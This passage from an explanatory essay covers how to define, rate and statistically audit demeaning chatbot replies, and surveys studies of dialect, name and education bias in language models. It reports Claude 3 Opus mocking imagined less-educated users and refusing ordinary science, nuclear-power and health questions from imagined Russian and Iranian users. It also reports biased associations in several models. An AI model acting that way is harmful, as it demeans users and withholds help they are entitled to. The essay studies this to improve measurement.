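Separate verdicts also discourage a company from fixing only the problems that are easy to see. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot with a rule against stereotypes. A system that followed the rule perfectly would never write that women don't make good scientists, but might still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. The paper cites earlier research in which reducing toxic sentences worsened bias across many outputs, a change that a company could miss if it checked only individual sentences.

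The revised test does not specify how large a difference must be to count as demeaning. A remark made to 62% of women and 9% of men is easy to judge, but one made to 11% of women and 9% of men is not. With enough replies, the observer can establish that a small difference is real, but not that it matters. Not every real difference is objectionable. OpenAI found that when users asked for a story, those with female-sounding names more often got a female protagonist. Some users may enjoy this and others may find it presumptuous, and both reactions are reasonable given the same replies.

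The test also does not settle the main philosophical disagreement. People who think that demeaning someone requires a disrespectful mind will look mainly at the company's choices. Those who care only about effects will want evidence of how the replies affected their readers, which none of this material provides.

Finally, the company holds much of the evidence the observer needs. Outsiders can judge the sentence itself, and they can often check for a pattern by repeating the request with different names. But they usually cannot see the instructions to raters or learn why a company released a system with a fault it had already found, so they can only guess at the company's reasons.

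## How to define, sample and count demeaning replies

An informed observer needs samples too large for one person to read, so other people or a model judge must read most of the replies. They need a definition they can apply without first settling what makes a reply demeaning. Emily Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research offer the most detailed one in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They start from Austin's distinction between what someone does in saying something and the effects of saying it.

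### What a sentence does and what it causes

A stock example is "Can you pass the salt?" The illocutionary act is a request. The perlocutionary effects are whatever happens next, which could be that someone passes the salt, passes the pepper or pours the salt on the floor. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts and the harm as a perlocutionary effect. They define harm as a text further entrenching a social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

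A rater can judge from a reply whether it insults a group, but finding out whether readers believed it or felt worse requires studying those readers.

To entrench a hierarchy, a text must do more than mention a group: it must also present a ranking of groups as right, give a reason for the ranking, encourage people to act on it, or deny that some group exists. A question about where the local gay community likes to meet doesn't entrench a hierarchy, because it only brings sexual orientation to mind.

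Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing compare people in different ways. Stereotyping presents a group's members as like one another and unlike everyone else, and treats the trait they supposedly share as a test of who really belongs, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart from others, without using the trait to decide who belongs. Erasing hides socially important differences, for example by suggesting that two minorities are basically the same.

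Demeaning takes four main forms, which these mild examples illustrate, with X standing for a group.

| What the text does to the group | Example |
|---|---|
| Stigmatises it, for instance as dangerous, dirty, immoral or unsuccessful | "X are not that successful, are they?" |
| Others it, by setting it apart from "us" | "X are just really different from the rest of us" |
| Simplifies it to a body part or a single trait, even a flattering one | "X are so brave in the face of so much adversity" |
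| Dehumanises it, by likening members to children, animals, diseases or objects | "Why are X always whining?" |

Each form can also appear as advice or a threat, such as telling readers to keep away from the group. The insult in OPEN is easy to classify because it stigmatises Muslims as dangerous. Demeaning and stereotyping are harder to tell apart, because a rater has to decide whether "the enemies of humanity" is meant as a characteristic of the true believer. One sentence can both demean and stereotype, so raters can tick both boxes.

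### Two earlier definitions

*Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett, 2021) uses the broader heading "denigration and stigmatization". Denigration covers labels that people have long used to demean others, and any output that has dehumanising associations or threatens people's "sense of security or dignity". Stigmatisation concerns ways of speaking. For example, a filter that scores African American English as more toxic than standard English stigmatises that dialect, even though the filter doesn't generate any text about anyone.

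Corvi and colleagues regard Blodgett's heading as essentially the same concept as demeaning, but their patterns describe what a text says about people, so the filter would be hard to fit into them. They disagree with Blodgett more openly about two other harms. Blodgett listed *alienation* (denying that a social category is relevant when it is) as a separate harm, but Corvi and colleagues treat it as a kind of erasing. Blodgett also listed the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues class this as an effect, which nobody can measure from outputs alone.

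Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied software that labels photographs. They say a system demeans a group when it suggests that its members are "less worthy of respect", which is close to Hellman's first condition. By this definition, a system demeans a religious group when it labels a photograph of the group's wedding clothes "costume". It also demeans a group when it applies "beautiful" less often to pictures of that group than to pictures of others, even though each label is a compliment.

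They also list *reifying* groups, which means treating their boundaries as natural and fixed, and denying people the chance to say for themselves which group they belong to. They think this denial can lead to stereotyping and demeaning. Corvi and colleagues think the order is the reverse, and that both reifying and the denial are consequences of what a text does.

The example of "beautiful" matters more to an assessor than that dispute, because the demeaning content shows up only in a comparison, like the remark in HIDDEN. Corvi and colleagues count patterns in single texts, and say their framework would need some adaptation to cover differences across many outputs.

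### Does the definition assume a speaker?

An illocutionary act is usually something a speaker means to do, and Corvi and colleagues describe it as an utterance's purpose. Like many philosophers, they say that chatbots have no intentions, so they rely on *uptake*, Austin's word for a hearer's grasp of what a speaker is doing. Chatbots follow the conventions of human conversation, so readers infer a purpose from a reply just as they would from a letter, and that inferred purpose is enough for the framework to apply.

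The framework therefore requires readers who can treat a text as if it had a speaker, even if it has no actual speaker. Its list includes threats because a reader can recognise a threat even though a chatbot may be unable to carry it out after the conversation ends.

If the act depends on what readers take the text to be doing, the framework has no rule for whose reading counts when readers differ, so an assessor still needs something like the informed observer. People who think that only minds can demean anyone can still use the resulting figures, as counts of texts that readers would take to be demeaning if a person had written them.

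### From a definition to rating instructions

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use demeaning text as their main example of how to measure a contested idea. Following political scientists, they separate two steps that AI researchers often treat as one. The first is to narrow the broad idea to an explicit definition, with a list of things to look for. The second is to build tools to find them, such as rating instructions or a model judge. People who can't check software can still debate a written definition. For example, disabled people might notice that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational".

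When researchers don't define a concept precisely, raters end up defining it themselves. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes. Both gave a general definition and left each paid worker to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly criticises the ad hoc way researchers currently choose among the kinds of unfairness that different communities want measured.

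The person writing the labeling instructions must first decide who will use them and how detailed the labels should be. They then choose which groups and patterns to cover and define the terms in those patterns, such as "animal". Corvi and colleagues recommend adding examples, counterexamples and borderline cases, then testing and revising the instructions.

In *FairPrism*, Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) gave raters looser instructions. They collected 5,000 English texts from language models, each with the human message that prompted it, and had raters label them for harms related to gender and sexuality. The instructions defined demeaning text as text that insults or disrespects a group, or someone readers may assume belongs to it, or that damages their reputation. Raters scored each text as "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" demeaning, and used the same scale for stereotyping.

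Some of their rules would help any assessor. A text that mentions a stereotype without endorsing it need not count as demeaning, so "I don't get why people say women should stay in the kitchen" may be harmless. Raters also saw the human message, which can change the verdict. For example, "Thank you!" is pleasant on its own, but not as a reply to "You're too pretty to be gay."

Corvi and colleagues re-examined six other texts that had caused labeling problems. Raters often disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!", perhaps because the definitions describe statements and this is an order. It fits a pattern in the newer list, advising people to treat a group like children. Another text is a man's remark that he looks at women as he looks at Ferraris, admiring them but knowing that he will never get one. It was not flagged in the *FairPrism* labels, but Corvi and colleagues find it both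 stereotyping and demeaning. They expect their more specific patterns to reduce disagreement, which is plausible, but they did not test this with raters.

*FairPrism* treats "Sally is terrible at math" as a milder version of the same claim about women. Corvi and colleagues say that it doesn't stereotype women at all, because it mentions no group, and Sally may simply be bad at math or may not even be human. This seems right for a single sentence, but by the same reasoning the remark to Emily in HIDDEN would never be counted, however many women received it.

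Raters can still help with HIDDEN if they judge whether a reply warns that the subject may be hard, rather than whether it is demeaning. They will mostly agree on whether the warning is there. The assessor can also hide the applicant's name from them. The assessor then compares the counts for women and men, and no one has to judge what the difference means until after that comparison.

### Which requests to test

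The rate of demeaning replies depends on which replies are counted. Wallach and colleagues distinguish replies to typical users from replies to people who are trying to provoke the system. The first set shows what an ordinary user is likely to see, while the second is more useful for finding faults to fix. For the first set, a company whose chatbot is already in use can randomly sample real conversations. Before release, a developer can't just replay conversations from an older product, because each message a user sends depends on the reply before it. Many developers therefore simulate users, and they need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

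To create the *FairPrism* texts, Fleisig and colleagues took prompts from collections of hateful and harmless text, and told some of the models to play an assistant that was "mean and rude". Because they wanted a wide range of harms, the share of demeaning text in *FairPrism* can't be used to estimate how often a user would see any, and the dataset is better suited to testing a judge.

To compare groups, an assessor needs paired prompts. Another position paper, *Position* (2026), includes a small model test and reports every prompt exactly. The tasks are to describe a job applicant, continue a story and give an account of a conflict at work. The person in each prompt is a Muslim woman, a Muslim man, a Christian woman or a Christian man, and no other word changes. Using all four combinations matters because a system might belittle Muslim women but not Muslim men or Christian women.

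The test also records how often the system refuses or deflects each version. Without that figure, a chatbot that declined every request about Muslims would have a perfect score for not demeaning them.

These prompts name the group openly and are about a third person, so they suit cases like OPEN. Testing a case like HIDDEN requires prompts that vary a sign of the user's own group.

A difference between paired replies does not by itself show harm. Blodgett criticises studies that treat any difference as bias and don't specify whom it hurts and how. Forcing the replies to match can also do harm. A slur against one group is not equally hateful when applied to another, and an account of persecution that doesn't name the victims would deny their history.

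Katzman and colleagues count five kinds of test in their field: looking for known bad outputs, comparing how often outputs occur for different groups, comparing accuracy, changing one feature of the input, and examining the system's internal workings. They conclude that none is definitive. A search for known insults would find OPEN but miss HIDDEN, and a comparison of paired replies could miss an insult that occurs equally often for every religion.

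### Who should rate the replies

As raters, language experts are good at spotting patterns, members of the affected groups know from experience how a phrase comes across, and paid online workers are cheaper but may need more training. Fleisig and colleagues chose online workers and tried to recruit a group that resembled the American population. Of their 206 raters, 51% were women, 36% described themselves as LGBTQ+ and 43% said they had faced discrimination because of their gender. Only 6% were Hispanic, compared with 18% of the population.

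They also accepted only workers who said that gender is distinct from the sex assigned at birth, to check that raters could recognise insults to transgender people. This probably improved recognition, but it also excluded one side of a public disagreement, so anyone using the labels should know about the rule.

The *FairPrism* researchers deleted the records linking raters' backgrounds to their ratings to protect their privacy, so nobody can use the dataset to find out whether a rater's identity affects the labels. Studies of comments written by people suggest that it does. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Nitesh Goyal and colleagues at Google asked three panels of Americans to rate the same online comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. The panels' ratings of comments about those identities differed significantly.

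Raters' judgments also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Matching a panel to the population by race and sex would not remove these differences. Both studies concern toxicity, which is a broader category than demeaning text, and neither shows which raters were right.

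### When raters disagree

Researchers commonly give each text to several raters and keep the majority's label. Blodgett objects that this treats the majority's understanding as correct and hides any disagreement. Her example is "All lives matter", which sounds harmless by itself but which many people hear as a dismissal of "Black lives matter". Researchers sometimes discard texts with low agreement to improve their data, but this removes the cases that need discussion.

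Suppose only one person in ten recognises a coded insult, and three randomly chosen raters read each reply. A majority vote will catch the insult only 2.8% of the time, because at least two of the three raters must recognise it. If one rater's objection is enough, the panel will catch it 27% of the time.

The more sensitive rule produces more false alarms. Suppose each of three raters independently objects to 2% of harmless replies by mistake. If one objection is enough, about 5.9% of harmless replies would be labelled demeaning, or 118 in every 2,000. A majority vote reduces that to about two. When fewer than one in a hundred replies are demeaning, false alarms far outnumber real cases under the more sensitive rule.

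It is probably best to use the two rules at different stages. If one person objects, the reply goes to a second panel, which includes members of the group and has to give reasons. The assessor should publish the individual ratings with the final verdict, as Fleisig and colleagues did with all 15,000 of theirs. They also asked raters where each text would be unacceptable. In 1,394 ratings, people said a text would put them off using the system for emails but not for creative writing, and in 750 they said the reverse. Some apparent disagreement about a text may therefore come from different assumptions about where it will appear.

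### Checking the measurement itself

A model judge can label millions of replies, but its overall score can hide its errors on particular kinds of text. Fleisig and colleagues tried three automatic hate-speech detectors on their texts. The three scored almost the same, 0.58 to 0.60 out of 1, on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But on texts that were stereotyping but not demeaning, one was right 64% of the time and the other two 25% and 22%. Today's language models are much more capable than those detectors, but an assessor should still check a judge separately for each pattern and each group.

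Two figures describe such a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless replies it does not flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that both must be measured on texts that people have already labelled. Sensitivity can be poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge checking AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it should have found.

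Even a judge that agrees with people could be measuring the wrong thing. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of check, ranging from whether the definition looks reasonable to how the measurement will affect people. One is whether the measure is distinct from measures of other things. When Tencent's Yuanbao told a user to get lost, the reply was hostile but unrelated to any group, so it should score high for hostility and zero for demeaning. Another is whether the measure fits what people already know, for example that demeaning text is a common source of complaints. This check suits OPEN but would count against a good measure of HIDDEN, because people don't complain about differences they can't see.

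Assessors should also check the consequences of measuring. A company that uses the scores to suppress replies may block help for the people it wants to protect, such as a gay user who asks for advice on writing about the insults he has faced.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 2,000 requests about a Muslim and 2,000 otherwise identical requests about a Christian. A model judge labels 12 of the replies about the Muslim and 4 of those about the Christian as demeaning. The rates are 0.6% and 0.2%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

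Another run would give slightly different counts. If the two samples are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.006 × 0.994/2,000 + 0.002 × 0.998/2,000) ≈ 0.0039,

or about 0.39 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 0.8 points. The result only just excludes zero, and if raters changed their minds about one of the 12 replies, it would no longer do so. The formula is also rough when counts are this small. If the two rates were really equal, 16 cases would still split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. The company has good reason to collect more replies, but not yet to announce a bias.

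The phrase "if the samples are independent" matters because these requests come in pairs. If both replies were demeaning in three of the pairs, the margin would shrink to about 0.31 points. But if the 2,000 replies came from only 20 requests that the company ran 100 times each, the margin could be much wider, since one badly worded request might account for most of the cases. One remedy is to recalculate the result many times, each time with a random selection of whole requests. For reviews of scientific papers, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a similar method that selects whole papers at random.

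The company also has to allow for the judge's mistakes. Suppose that it catches 80% of demeaning replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If *θ* is the true rate, the judge will flag a share *p* of all replies, where

*p* = 0.8*θ* + 0.001(1 − *θ*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general form of this equation and solves it for the true rate, which here gives

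*θ* = (*p* − 0.001)/0.799.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests.

| | Requests about a Muslim | Requests about a Christian |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge flagged | 12 | 4 |
| Of those, probable false alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Demeaning replies it probably missed | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate before correction | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Rate after correction | 0.63% | 0.13% |

The correction barely changes the rate for Muslims, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. For Christians, half of the flagged replies were probably harmless. After the correction, the rate for Muslims is five times the rate for Christians, up from three times. The evidence is no stronger, because the correction also widens the margin of error, to about 0.49 points around a difference of 0.50 points.

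The corrected figures also depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless replies instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate for Christians would be zero. Few tests of judges are large enough to tell those two rates apart. In the study of scientific reviews, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments made the same point. It was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that people had labelled as different, which is a good result for that purpose. A judge with the same error rate here would wrongly flag about 64 in 2,000 harmless replies, far more than the 12 and 4 that the company is trying to interpret.

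People can read 16 flagged replies in a few minutes and discard the false alarms, but the missed cases are harder to find. The unflagged replies about Muslims probably include two or three demeaning ones, and a random sample of 200 would most likely contain none of them. The company could instead mix known demeaning replies into the set the judge reviews and count how many it flags. But if the planted replies are crude and the missed ones are subtle, this test will overstate how well the judge detects demeaning replies.

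The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on everything it reads. Suppose it caught 80% of insults to Muslims but only 40% of insults to Christians, perhaps because its developers had worried less about those. The corrected rate for Christians would then be about 0.25%, and the difference would shrink from 0.50 points to about 0.38, so about a quarter of the apparent gap would have come from the judge. If a judge flags bad replies hardly more often than good ones, the correction's denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply.

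### When a test finds nothing

Now suppose the company tests 1,000 replies about a third religion and finds none demeaning. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. By the usual standard, then, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is higher than the rate the company found for Christians.

If a sample contains no demeaning replies, dividing three by the number of replies gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 replies with no demeaning ones.

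The 0.3% limit assumes that the judge catches every demeaning reply. If it catches 80% of them, the limit rises to nearly 0.4%, and if it catches only 20%, the limit rises to 1.5%. If nobody has measured how many the judge catches, a score of zero sets no useful limit.

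## What tests of language models have found

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on standard tests for open prejudice. One test describes an ambiguous situation and asks a question that people might be tempted to answer with a stereotype. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test that asked GPT-4 to match a list of words with either "black" or "white". In one reply, it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Other researchers have looked for similar contrasts in how models treat people with different dialects, backgrounds and names.

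### Open hostility and word associations

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are…". Nearly all the models without post-training, and some with it, clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others. This is fairly close to OPEN, although a sentence about "us" need not name a particular group, such as a religion.

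Bai and colleagues tested eight models after post-training, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words into categories, but looked at which words a model paired instead of how fast it answered. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, who later repeated the test on newer models, score each reply as

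*s* = *a* + *b* − 1,

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the two word lists that the model pairs as the stereotype predicts. Random pairing gives 0 on average. A completely stereotyped reply, such as GPT-4's list of pleasant and unpleasant words, gives 1. In another reply GPT-4 paired five of seven sciences with "boy" and five of seven humanities with "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

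Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except those about Asian and Hispanic names. They also asked the models to make small decisions. In one, a married couple, Ben and Julia, were to lead two workshops, one on management and one on weddings, and GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. The biases were weaker in decisions than in word pairing. Yet GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar gap between direct and indirect tests in several other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1.

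Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to sort adjectives by colour, so the word test is weak evidence of what users read. The workshop decision is closer to HIDDEN, because someone has to lead each workshop and the problem appears only across many replies.

### What models associate with a dialect

A user's spelling and grammar can also reveal their group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They put tweets in the dialect and their standard American English translations into separate prompts, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race.

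The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The associations with the dialect were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since such studies began in 1933. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain this well.

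In their preprint, Hofmann and colleagues describe hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These results show that the associations can affect a decision, but they don't measure how often this happens, because no sensible court would decide a case this way.

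*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, with sentences in standard German. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives. The bias was stronger when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person simply used one. By contrast, prompts that named African Americans had drawn praise. Perhaps developers had trained their models to be careful about race in America without considering German dialects, though the study does not test this explanation.

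### How dialect speakers rated the replies

All these experiments measured the probability a model assigned to unflattering adjectives that no user ever saw. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied complete replies instead in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo informal messages in ten varieties of English, mostly about everyday topics such as travel and family news. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales. The team collected ratings of 879 examples, including some from later tests in which the models imitated the writer's style.

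Replies to the other eight varieties of English scored on average 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping and 15% higher for condescension than replies to standard American and British English. These percentages compare average ratings, so they don't measure how many replies were demeaning. For example, if replies to standard English had averaged 1.6 out of 5 for demeaning content, a 25% higher average would be 2.0, and most replies might still have seemed harmless.

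Speakers of Indian and Jamaican English rated the replies as the most demeaning. Speakers of African American English gave some of the mildest ratings, and they saw no more stereotyping than speakers of standard English did. This is surprising given the results of Hofmann and colleagues, who included an earlier version of GPT-3.5 in their tests. A model can evidently have a negative association with a dialect without expressing it in a conversational reply to someone who uses it.

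Fleisig and colleagues also told the models to imitate the writer's style. This increased stereotyping in GPT-3.5's replies, and raters scored GPT-4's imitations 18% higher for stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. However, GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of the messages and sounded warmer. One Singaporean found an exaggerated imitation of Singapore English "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian was pleased that the chatbot responded "like people like me". The researchers did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so the study does not show how it responded to dialect speakers by default.

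Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so some of the gap between varieties could come from some groups rating more strictly. The messages also came from different sources, including letters, Reddit posts and text messages, which makes the varieties harder to compare. Speakers rated replies to the non-standard varieties as about 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the higher ratings those replies got for demeaning content. The team suggests that people may see standard English as respectful.

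### Users described as less educated

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They told the models about the user directly by putting a short autobiography before each question. One imaginary user was a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars.

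Claude 3 Opus declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 almost never declined. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. The 43.74% appears to be a share of the refusals. If so, and if American and foreign users in this group asked equal numbers of questions, roughly 3% of all Claude's answers to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

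Asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began one of those answers with "I tink da monkey gonna learn". Another opened with "Well shucks" and explained that biology "wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk". The phrase "us country folk" suggests that Claude had taken the autobiography as a part to play and was answering as the user. If so, such replies would come from misunderstanding an odd prompt. They would still caricature people with little schooling, and somebody who really wrote that way would have good reason to feel mocked.

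Claude also answered less accurately for the less educated users. In a version of the experiment that matched the users' hobbies and other details, it answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no autobiography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the autobiographies, most of which GPT-4 wrote for the less educated users, were exaggerated. Few people introduce themselves at such length before asking a question, but the researchers argue that chatbots increasingly store personal details and use them in later conversations. The conference version of their paper appeared in 2026 but covers the same three models, so its figures are not as recent as its date suggests.

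### Names in real conversations

OpenAI's study of users' names is the closest to HIDDEN. Eloundou and colleagues used a model to sort about 11.4 million real requests, 30% of which fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice. Six OpenAI models answered the requests with the user's first name changed. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, without being told which had gone to a woman, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

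Some pairs look stereotyped by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that fitted the stereotype in reverse:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs.

For the five newer models, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% on a random sample of English requests and below 1% on every task. The rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality between replies to women and men, or between replies to different racial groups.

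The researchers also had GPT-4o look for milder differences. Across all chats, it judged the woman's reply to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time and more "positive and encouraging" 50.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The second gap is too small for any user to notice, though the result sounds like HIDDEN. The measurement is also shaky, because GPT-4o's judgements of simple language agreed only moderately with people's. The researchers call this part of the study a proof of concept.

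People's judgments of harmful gender stereotypes correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users, so the low rates for race deserve less trust. The study covered only the first message of each conversation, only in English, and only what a name reveals. It could not have detected the differences that Fleisig and colleagues found, because changing a name does not change the user's dialect. OpenAI was also testing its own products, and outsiders cannot check the result against the private conversations it used.

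### Why the figures look so different

Much of the gap between Poole-Dayan and colleagues' figure of 43.74% and Eloundou and colleagues' figure of one in a thousand comes from what the researchers counted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose users whom they expected models to treat badly, then looked for condescension among replies that had already gone wrong. Eloundou and colleagues averaged over everything people ask, including sums and spelling corrections, where a stereotype is unlikely to appear.

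An average can also conceal a very large difference on one request, such as the one for "ece" projects, where ChatGPT suggested engineering to Anthony 95% of the time and to Ashley half the time. If raters counted every contrast between engineering for him and education for her as a harmful stereotype, the net rate for this one request would be

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45,

or 45%. If one request in a thousand behaved like this and the rest showed no difference at all, the overall rate would be 0.045%, comfortably below OpenAI's figure. Yet even this large difference was fragile. When the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5", it disappeared. Anyone who tested a single wording could have reported either a serious bias or none.

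A low rate can still produce many cases. If a system received a hypothetical 200 million requests a day and answered each one twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, a net rate of 0.05% would mean 100,000 more stereotyped contrasts than reversed ones every day. No single user would see a contrast, whereas one mocking imitation of a villager's English is obvious to whoever receives it. Deciding what to fix first requires knowing how common each problem is and how bad each case is, and these studies do not measure both on one scale.

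### Side effects of post-training

Post-training considerably reduced some of these differences. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses feedback on a model's own answers. On the 19 tasks they checked, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as after it. This is good evidence that post-training can change more than a model's most obvious insults, since the stereotypes were mostly too subtle for a user to notice.

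The evidence on dialect is less encouraging. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models openly associated with African Americans improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives they associated with African American English went only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An ordinary rating task would not reveal a link between a verb form and the word "lazy".

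*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 70B's association of "black" with negative words was stronger after post-training. The study tested the model before and after post-training with 9,232 closely matched prompts. When the prompts asked directly whether "black" went with guilt, weapons or bad qualities, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked the model to pair the words itself, the share of replies that linked "black" with the negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

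To find out why, the team examined a smaller Llama 3 model. They took its internal activity for the word "black" in a pairing task and copied it into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. After post-training, the model leaned towards colour. The researchers concluded that the model no longer recognised the task as being about race and so did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. When they replaced the activity with a version that clearly concerned race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

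This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence of racial bias. If the model takes "black" as a colour, it may link the word with "revolver" as much because of the colour of guns or the word's use for dark moods as because of associations with Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time, which is below neutral. Bai and colleagues also found weaker associations for African names than for the word "black". The rise to 91.4% is therefore a warning about hidden effects of training, but it is poor evidence that post-training made the model more hostile to Black people.

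Post-training can also replace insults with flattery. GPT-3's strongest overt associations with African Americans were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". These words are much kinder, but four of the five could describe a stage performer, and associating Black people with entertainment is an old stereotype. In the same study, many of the jobs that models matched with African American English were in music and comedy. These lists do not show how often a chatbot gives such compliments in ordinary conversation.

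Refusals are another possible harm. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused about 20% of the decision tasks, most often when the subject was guilt or weapons, but none of the word-pairing tasks. Refusing to say which of two people is more likely to be guilty seems sensible. A refusal reported by Poole-Dayan and colleagues is harder to defend. Claude 3 Opus answered a school-science question about which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat when given no information about the user. When the same question came from an imaginary Russian user, it replied that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested fishing or folk music instead. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also declined questions about nuclear power, women's health and Judaism.

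Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that post-training taught Claude to withhold information from people it might mislead, but they did not test the model before post-training to check.

### Newer models

Companies have replaced nearly all the models in these studies, so the rates from 2024 are out of date. In a more recent study, from February 2026, Apsel and Jones took the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and ran each 50 times on newer models, with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives average scores, where 0 is unbiased and 1 is completely stereotyped.

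| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. The Claude comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning because the researchers only switched a setting. The Llama model had no such setting, so they told it to think step by step.

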